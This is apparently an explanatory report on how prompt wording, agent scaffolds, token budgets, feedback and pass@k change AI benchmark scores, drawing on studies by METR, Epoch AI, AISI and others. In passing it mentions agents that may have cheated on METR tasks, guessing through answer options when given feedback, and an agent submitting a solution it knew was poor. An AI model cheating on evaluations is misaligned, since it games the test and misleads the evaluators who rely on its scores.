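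Two of the scaffolds lowered the overall share of safe answers by only 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call to the model, or "worker", and combines the replies. In a sample of runs, Gringras found signs of answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. The workers were answering open-ended questions, and the final step had to turn their replies into a choice between options the workers had not seen.

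Gringras put the answer options back for 200 questions from the bias and truthfulness benchmarks. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. Missing options therefore probably explain much of the drop for most of these models. Restoring the options may not account for all of the recovery, because the new prompts also told the workers to consider them, which could have helped on its own.

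In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The difference was largest on the sycophancy questions, where the share of safe answers was 19.6 percentage points higher in open-ended form. The format also changed the models' ranking, with GPT-5.2 first on multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 first on open-ended ones. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and grading. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the work, reports a gap of 16.2 points on the bias benchmark, but the revised paper reports 4.8. The gap shrank because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% between the two versions, while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%.

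The experiment included 50 MMLU questions as a capability comparison, and here multiple choice gave the higher score, 85.4% against 76.2%. Guessing could account for much of this. If the models knew 76.2% of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest, their multiple-choice score would be

$$0.762 + \frac{1 - 0.762}{4} \approx 0.82$$

which covers about six of the nine points. Faulty questions could explain some of the gap too. Three of the open-ended questions still referred to the missing options, and leaving them out reduced the gap for direct questions from 8.8 points to 6.0.

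### When wording still matters

Some wording changes alter the model's task. Gringras also had models review their answers, varying only the review instructions and not the number of calls. A forceful instruction to look for bias lowered all six models' accuracy on the bias benchmark, from a drop of 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 points for Mistral Large 2. Models became more likely to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. The mildest instructions changed accuracy by less than four points.

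For a strong reasoning model on a multiple-choice test, ordinary rewording is a minor cause of disagreement, provided the grader can read the answers. If two teams differ by 15 points under those conditions, they should check the host, the reasoning setting and the grading before the phrasing. Wording is a more likely cause with small or older models, or when it changes the task, how much working the model can write or whether the grader can find its answer. Teams can check this if they publish the details that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends: the exact template, the sampling settings, the question order, the number of prompts they tried and how they combined the results. Prompts can also have a large effect on agents, according to Epoch AI.

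## Scaffolds and tools

An agent's scaffold includes its prompt and also determines what tools the model can use, how much of its earlier work it can see and when an attempt ends. Changing the scaffold has moved a model's score by less than one percentage point in some experiments and by more than 30 in others. The effect depends on the model, the task and the quality of the scaffold used for comparison.

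### Three designs

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. ReAct, a standard design, uses only the basic agent loop. The model issues a command to run the test, reads the error message, issues a command to open the file named in it, and continues like this until it submits a repair. The model can respond to each result, but nothing in the loop makes it plan ahead or check its work.

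In a plan-then-execute scaffold, the model first writes a plan without using tools, for example to run the test, read the relevant file, correct it and run the test again. A new call to the model then carries out the plan with tools. A plan can keep the model focused during a long attempt, but the model writes it before seeing the error message, so the plan may be based on a wrong guess.

METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, developed a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. One model plays all the roles, and each action takes four steps:

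1. An advisor suggests a strategy.
2. Several actors, working in parallel, each propose an action, such as different edits to the faulty file.
3. Several raters compare the proposals.
4. The scaffold executes the highest-rated action and adds the result to the record.

The raters can pass over a poor proposal that a ReAct agent might have carried out, but Triframe needs several calls to the model for every action.

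Commercial scaffolds are closer to ReAct. According to METR, OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files, while Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both have much more elaborate prompts than ReAct or Triframe, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each developer has optimised its scaffold for its own models.

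### Tools and memory

A model can fail a task because of its tools. Mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold for programming tasks, provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, so an agent has to run slow jobs in the background and wait for them. Two other scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared all three and found that Pi and OpenCode gave agents one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grader crashed, which counted as a failure.

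Tools can also change how a model solves a problem. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

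Memory matters just as much on long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the record of a long attempt can exceed that limit. The scaffold can then drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary (compaction).

In the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold that OpenAI criticised, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model thought less before each move and followed more coherent strategies. It used a sixth of the output tokens. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI gives scores only for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

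### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's two labelled results for ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter, as set up for Astra, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The scores depend on whether the model solves the games and how many actions it needs compared with people.

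| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, but these are the best results from each harness, at different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 36 points. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and very little in the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even without reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's gain at that setting presumably came from how it handles the rest of the record. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

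The Standard score measures how Astra compares with other models under the same minimal conditions, including how well it manages its own notes. The Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. Comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, so its lead under the same conditions was 55 points rather than 92.

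### The GAIA experiment

Astra's two scores come from one model on one benchmark. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models. Starace published the hypotheses and method before collecting data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The study used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each.

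The three scaffolds were ReAct, plan-then-execute and planner-actor-rater. In the last, a planner writes a short list of next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater checks the answer and sends it back for more work if it seems wrong. Starace modelled this scaffold loosely on Triframe, but Triframe's raters compare proposed actions before the agent takes them.

The table shows Level 2 scores, counting runs that ended in an error as wrong. The gap is the difference in percentage points between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

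| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute | Gap | Gap without runs hit by the software defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 is the largest in the experiment, but Starace calculated it without the attempts that a software defect ended. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's published software library could not read. The resulting errors ended 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 attempts with planner-actor-rater and 53 with plan-then-execute, but none with ReAct.

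Starace considers 28 the corrected figure, but leaving out the affected attempts assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. They may have been on harder questions, because the error arose when the testing software had shortened a long record and removed earlier web addresses from it. Counting them all as failures is too pessimistic, since Opus would surely have got some right. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28.

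Differences in tools also make the gap hard to interpret. The ReAct agents had a full web browser, while the others had a web search tool and a text editor. The ReAct agents' lower scores on Level 2 could therefore come from the loop, the tools or both. Planner-actor-rater and plan-then-execute used identical tools, so comparing them shows the effect of design more clearly. For Opus, they differed by only 4 points, or 1 point without the affected runs. Plan-then-execute scored 11 points higher for Gemini, whose runs all finished, but 20 points lower for Haiku. Design alone can therefore make a large difference, but which design scores higher depends on the model.

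Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off to save money, although the original plan was to turn it on. A reasoning model already does some planning before it acts, so a separate planning step might help it less, just as asking it to think step by step helps it less. The gaps could be smaller with reasoning turned on, which is how most people use these models.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was true of Anthropic's models on Level 1, where the gaps, excluding the affected runs, were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It was not true on Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model may cope with any reasonable scaffold on easy questions and still benefit from a better one on hard questions, but five models are too few to establish a rule.

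The records show that ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on Level 2, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater agents and 6 for plan-then-execute agents. When a tool returned an error, ReAct agents still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for plan-then-execute. The rater may catch mistakes, or a written plan may help an agent continue after a failed step, but Starace did not test either explanation. Contrary to a prediction, planning did not help most with questions about attached documents, though there were only 16 such questions.

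### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time. METR has mostly measured it with the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. Critics say these scaffolds are too weak and that Claude Code and Codex should do much better, because their developers have worked so hard to make them good at software engineering. If so, METR's published figures would understate what the models can do.

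In February 2026, METR published a comparison of scaffolds. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 again with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex. It then compared the time horizons using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and redoes the calculation to show how much the answer depends on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

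METR checked whether technical faults had reduced the commercial scaffolds' performance. It read transcripts of tasks where the scaffolds had done much worse, and rescored some correct answers that the grader had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

The transcripts contain possible reasons why these products did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code noted at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of starting again. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, whereas agents attempt METR's tasks with no human input.

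METR's result is good evidence that Claude Code and Codex would not have greatly raised its figures for these two models. METR also compared each product with whichever of its own two scaffolds preliminary tests suggested was stronger for that model (ReAct for Opus 4.5, Triframe for GPT-5). But a non-significant difference does not show that two scaffolds are equal. METR's adapted versions of the products were still rough, and it thought that better prompting could improve them moderately. It also tested ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may be better at using Codex. METR's researcher doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would still be substantial.

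Other teams have found large gains from Claude Code with the same model. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The gain from Claude Code is not a fixed number of points, so these results do not contradict METR's, which came from different tasks and compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. METR's ReAct, for instance, is much simpler than CORE-Agent.

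METR has since widened its choice of scaffolds. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Code and Codex, alongside ReAct and Triframe, among the scaffolds METR considers for each model. METR uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix obvious problems, then measures the model's time horizon on a separate, larger set of tasks.

### Scaffold effects on SWE-bench

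Programming benchmarks provide some of the clearest evidence of how scaffolds affect scores because automatic tests can grade the work. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, apparently in percentage points. These are maximums, so the gap between two typical scaffolds is probably smaller.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Starace, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger gap for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Elicitation covers more than the scaffold, so the scaffold may not account for the full 29 points.

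More recent models can be much less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Dan and colleagues ran three openly released models on 642 corrected SWE-bench Pro tasks, using the scaffolds mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of the tasks with almost every scaffold, so their scores had little room to rise. This does not seem to fully explain why changing the scaffold affected them so little, because their scores also varied little on the 51 hardest tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of these and Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, while Inkling solved 21 to 32, depending on the scaffold. All three scaffolds could run commands and edit code, which may have been enough for the stronger models.

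Across all the runs, the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, and the model accounted for only 2.7%. Most of the variance came from differences between tasks and from variation between runs. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number with all three scaffolds.

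Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a very different estimate using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. After allowing for cost and the choice of benchmark, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two studies compared different kinds of scaffolds. Dan and colleagues used three general programming scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared scaffolds built for particular benchmarks with one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on that baseline, and they call the analysis, which Claude Opus carried out under their guidance, a first pass.

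### Whether rankings survive

Changing the scaffold could change every model's score without changing how the models rank. Starace reports that *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. It found that when the scaffold changed, predictions of absolute scores became less accurate, but the rank order remained stable.

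Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found that this varies by benchmark. They estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. For a benchmark with many tasks, their measure approaches

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{model}\times\text{scaffold}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance from differences between models that persist across scaffolds, and $V_{\text{model}\times\text{scaffold}}$ is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their ranking, so its effect does not appear in the formula.

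The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Even on CORE-Bench, where agreement was highest, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 swapped places when the HAL team changed the scaffold. These findings may fit with Ndzomga's because a ranking of models that differ widely in ability can stay broadly stable while models of similar ability change places.

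Adding more tasks does little to fix the problem. Hardy and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, because every new task would use the same few scaffolds. Rankings of complete agents were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A leaderboard can therefore rank agents reliably and still be a poor guide to which underlying model is better.

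Gundlach and colleagues also found substantial reordering on most of the benchmarks they examined, though not on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On GAIA, replacing the general scaffold with one designed for research helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that made agents debug their own code helped every model. Both teams used data from the same leaderboard, so their findings do not independently confirm each other.

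Small experiments can exaggerate changes in ranking. Parra and Xie ran three models with four scaffolds on 15 tau-bench tasks. ReAct gave the lowest score for all three models, and changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points. But when they repeated one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 unchanged, the model's score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

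Using a common scaffold costs less, is easier to reproduce and prevents evaluators from putting more work into a model they favour. But which model scores higher can depend on the scaffold chosen. In Starace's Level 2 results without the affected runs, Opus 4.7 beat Gemini by 9 points with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini beat Opus by 4 points with plan-then-execute. Neither lead is very secure with 86 questions, but a team that had tried only one of these scaffolds would not have known that the other could change the order.

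Finding the best scaffold for each model reduces that risk, but it takes more work, and a model may score higher because its evaluators tried more scaffolds. Picking the highest of several scores also tends to select lucky runs. METR reduces this problem by using separate development and test sets, so luck during the search does not carry over to the final measurement. Developers keep updating commercial scaffolds, so another team may be unable to reproduce a result that relied on one.

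Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing with the scaffold that people will use if the goal is to predict everyday performance. Hardy and colleagues recommend that claims about the models themselves be tested by running the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. This is better than using a single common scaffold, and even one alternative could have revealed the change in ranking between Opus and Gemini.

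In a test for dangerous capabilities, a poor scaffold is a bigger problem than an unequal comparison, since an agent that fails because it lacks a suitable tool could make the model look safe.

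## Token budgets, repeated attempts and feedback

An agent with a good scaffold can still fail because it runs out of tokens. Evaluators limit each attempt to control costs, and an attempt that reaches the limit normally counts as a failure, even if the agent was one command away from finishing. An agent can use up several million tokens quickly because the limit often covers the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, and the scaffold sends the growing record of the attempt back to the model at every step. At an average of 100,000 tokens per call, 100 calls use 10 million tokens.

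Agents generally need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would need. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated 20-hour network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed token limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first. However, tasks of similar length can need very different numbers of tokens, and AISI has checked the trend only in software and cybersecurity.

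An agent that hits its token limit would not necessarily have succeeded with more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model, labelled Model E, regularly reached its limit on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate. The model may have spent the extra tokens without getting closer to a solution.

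### Success curves

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can measure how the score changes as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues did this for 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, they ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects
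- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-bench Pro, the set of long programming tasks
- HealthBench, in which a language model marks answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors

For the other two benchmarks, The Last Ones and a suite of 71 shorter hacking challenges, the researchers reused AISI's earlier results, which cover a partly different set of models.

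The main experiment used one simple ReAct scaffold with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if a second language model judged that three in a row were the same. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five, it received feedback on whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer earned). In the other five, it received only confirmation that each answer had been saved.

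Let $s_i$ be the best score that attempt $i$ achieved, and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it had used when it first achieved that score. The cumulative success curve gives the average score at each budget $t$, over $N$ attempts:

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if the attempt reached its best score within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. The curve never falls, because a right answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This scoring favors the runs without feedback, since a real user given several answers would not know which to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those runs, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

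They measured how fast the curve was still rising at the limit, or cap, with

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}(2)}$$

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 47% at 5 million tokens and 50% at 10 million. The last doubling added 3 points, and $3/0.301$ is about 10, so the score is rising at about 10 points per tenfold increase. If that rate continued, the model would score about 60% at 100 million tokens, but curves often flatten and the formula cannot predict where.

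McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak when a score rises by less than 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Scores were still rising faster than that for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and for all ten models on the shorter hacking challenges at 50 million, so the final scores on both are lower bounds on what the models can do. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

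A curve can level off for several reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have levelled off because it was too weak to get further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. The rule against repeated answers could also flatten a curve by ending attempts early. When models received no feedback, the rule ended at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, and few of those attempts came near the token limit. A scaffold that pushed the model harder to try something new might have kept some of those scores rising.

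The score read from the curve at 5 million tokens can also differ slightly from the score in a test with a 5-million limit. METR found that some models' scores jumped just before the limit because its scaffold reminded them to submit when tokens were running low. An agent with a smaller budget would get that reminder earlier.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The next table compares the score at the budget evaluators typically allow with the score at McFadyen and colleagues' limit. Where typical budgets vary, the table uses the largest. Gains are in points, averaged across models, and the figures after ± appear to be standard deviations. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

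| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

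Per tenfold increase in budget, scores on TerminalBench rose nearly as much as scores on FrontierMath. TerminalBench's total gain looks small because its budget grew by only about a third. HealthBench scores barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

In its account of this work, AISI reports that larger budgets raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%, far more than the table shows. The results differ because AISI measures the gain from a starting budget of 1 million tokens, and most of the improvement came before the budget reached the larger sizes that some evaluators already allow.

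Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam differed widely between models, with a spread almost as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is about one and a half problems. Those problems are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

Hacking tasks provide more evidence that large budgets matter. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a security company. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further point took more tokens than the last.

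METR found less benefit from larger token budgets on software tasks. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR set the limit that high partly because the interface it had to use made its scaffold consume more tokens per action. The same token limit can therefore allow one agent fewer actions than another.

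Even within cybersecurity, extra spending helps more on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower budgets retrospectively to completed runs. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but on BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some lower-scoring runs. An attacker can often use extra tokens to try another command, whereas a defender looking at the wrong records may just read more of them.

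Time limits can have similar effects. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks that should be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes, improving most in the one of three task categories where it had been weakest. Finding the right difficulty takes time because an agent cannot do it by reasoning alone and has to run the other model on a draft, see how often it succeeds and adjust the draft. The two sets of runs also differed in some other ways, so time may not account for the entire gain.

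### Repeated submissions and feedback

Many evaluations accept only one answer per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing more submissions raised the share of attempts with a correct answer on all five benchmarks, by between 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. For HealthBench, they counted an answer as correct if it scored above a fixed threshold. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, 90% of the gain came within three submissions, but on Humanity's Last Exam it took 12 or 13.

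Telling the model whether its answer was right made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Runs with and without feedback both got credit for any correct answer, so feedback did not help by showing the model which answer to keep. A likely reason for the extra gain is that, without feedback, a model confident in a wrong answer keeps submitting it until the repetition rule ends the attempt, while feedback leads it to look for another.

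With feedback, a model can also gain points by guessing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could have tried each option until one was right. Some of the remaining questions may still have only a few plausible answers. If so, part of the 25.2 points would come from eliminating wrong answers rather than from expertise.

On SWE-bench Pro, further submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, a smaller but statistically significant difference. Feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. Agents on TerminalBench can already run programs and see the results, which may make an official verdict less useful. But with feedback, they reached 90% of their gain within 5 submissions, compared with 14 without it.

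More submissions also give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. A language model graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, so McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample of its decisions against two stronger models. The grader had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten attempts would produce a false success at most 0.5% of the time, far too rarely to explain the gains.

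### Pass@k

An evaluator can also start again from scratch. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability of $p = 0.3$ of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%.

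A benchmark average of 30% does not support the same calculation. Suppose the model solves half the tasks with probability 0.6 and can never solve the other half. Its average is still 30%, but

$$\text{pass@}5 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-0.4^5\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) \approx 0.49$$

Retries help only with tasks the model sometimes solves, so two teams using different task sets could both measure 30% on single attempts but get pass@5 scores of 83% and 49%.

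One run per task cannot distinguish these possibilities. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why in terms of the distribution of $p$ across tasks. Single runs reveal only its average, $\mathbb{E}[p]$, while retries depend on its higher moments as well. For two attempts,

$$\text{pass@}2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p] - \mathbb{E}[p^2]$$

which is 51% if every task has $p = 0.3$ and 42% if half have $p = 0.6$ and half have $p = 0$. Evaluators need to repeat each task to estimate $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$.

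The standard way to calculate pass@k from repeated runs comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). If $c$ of $n$ runs on a task succeed, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs chosen from the $n$ all failed. With two successes in five runs, the estimate of pass@2 is $1 - 3/10$, or 70%. Putting the measured success rate of 40% into the simpler formula gives 64%, and Chen and colleagues show that this formula underestimates pass@k on average. The better estimate needs at least $k$ runs per task, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so a team with five runs per task has to extrapolate to estimate pass@100.

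Epoch AI's tests on unsolved mathematics problems show how much tasks can differ. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open when Epoch AI assembled the set in August 2026. An agent has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. With one attempt and a $300 budget per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

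Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the first two problems every time. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so repeating the original test might never have produced them. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI kept Astra's official score at 3% because the extra attempts did not follow the benchmark's rules.

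AI could solve some of the problems left unsolved in Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Those results came from outside the test, so they don't show what Astra could have done with more money.

A model can solve new problems on a second attempt even if its score stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems through OpenAI's web app and six through Epoch AI's scaffold. Only four problems were solved in both runs, so the model solved eight different problems in total.

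Combining the results of different models produces an even higher figure. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on that task. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR calls the 10-hour figure heavily biased upward because the calculation uses the luckiest agent's result on each task, chosen after the results are known, and it may include runs in which an agent cheated.

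### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent usually uses about ten times as much computing in ten attempts as in one. McFadyen and colleagues kept the total token budget fixed to separate the benefit of restarting from that of extra computing. They compared one long attempt (serial scaling) with ten attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens (parallel scaling), counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

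| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

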